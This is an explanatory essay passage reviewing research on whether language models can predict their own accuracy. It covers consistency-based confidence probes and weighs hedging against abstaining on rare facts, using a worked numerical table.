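*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. The researchers trained ten small open models, each with a linear probe, on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and the test questions covered different topics from the training questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 after training, compared with 0.04 for the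 untrained models' verbal estimates.

They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and *M* is the number of options. The formula does not depend on which option is right. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, although its chance of being right is 1%.

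For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, confidence again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy.

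Their explanation is that a model can detect how consistent its own answers are on any question, but can learn where it tends to be wrong only from labeled examples of similar questions. A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case it has no internal signal of the error.

Each kind of tracking has a weakness on rare facts. Given enough graded questions about the birthplaces of obscure players, a model could learn that it is usually wrong about them. This would help it set a suitable threshold, but would not necessarily help it identify the few players whose birthplaces it knows. Checking whether its repeated answers agree could identify those players if its guesses about the others vary across many cities, but not if it guesses the same large city every time.

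Consistency could also explain ESMA's gains, since a model should answer more consistently when it has just learned a fact than when it has to guess. The two studies do not conflict on this point. Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models that are small by current standards, and nobody has repeated their analysis with free-form questions sorted by rarity.

### Expressing doubt instead of declining

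Yona and colleagues propose that models should answer and express how uncertain they are. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning does not count as one. Faithful uncertainty, as they call it, requires the wording to match the model's internal state. A model should use "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a conflicting one.

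The main argument for hedging is that it keeps the correct answers that abstention would withhold, which were more than half of all correct answers in the paper's own simulation. Training a model to hedge in line with how often it contradicts itself is also easier than training it to be truthful, because a developer can measure contradictions without knowing the right answer.

The example of 100 answers, again with a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, shows how the benefit depends on rarity. An abstaining system withholds every answer below the threshold, while a hedging system gives those answers with a warning.

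| Drafts right, of 100 | Above threshold: right | Above threshold: wrong | Below threshold: right | Below threshold: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (common facts) | 45 | 12 | 15 | 28 |
| 20 (rare facts) | 15 | 24 | 5 | 56 |

On common facts, 35% of the hedged answers are right, so giving them is better than declining if a wrong one does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. On rare facts only 8% are right, so the harm has to be less than about one-eleventh of the good. Whether the harm is that small depends on how people treat a hedged answer. Someone who looks it up loses a minute, but someone who remembers the date and forgets the warning ends up with a false belief.

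Hedging does not address the errors above the threshold, 12 in the first row and 24 in the second. This is the most serious objection to the proposal, and Yona and colleagues accept it. They call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. A model that always names the same wrong birthplace can be perfectly faithful when it says it is confident. Mistral repeated about two-thirds of its confident errors through ten further samples, so this case is common.

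Training could also teach a model to express uncertainty without relying on its own error signals. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever it meets a rare name. This habit would look like good self-monitoring on a mix of well-known and obscure facts, but on obscure facts alone the model would hedge every answer, right or wrong. Examples that teach hedging also go out of date, because the facts a model is unsure of change during training.

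The case for abstention is that it can prevent errors altogether. A refusal leaves no false date for the reader to remember. In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. They don't rule out hedging, but they note that it would be odd for a model to say it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

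The strongest objection to abstention is that it withholds correct answers, and this loss is greatest where facts are rare and the threshold has to be strict. Abstaining is also no better than hedging at catching confident errors. Both policies depend on the same error signal, so an error that passes the threshold reaches the reader without a warning under either policy.

Below the threshold, whether the model should refuse or answer with a warning depends on how far it can narrow down the answer. A random guess at a birthday is no more useful to the reader than a refusal. But if the model can narrow someone's birthplace to two towns, naming both with a warning gives the reader somewhere to start looking.
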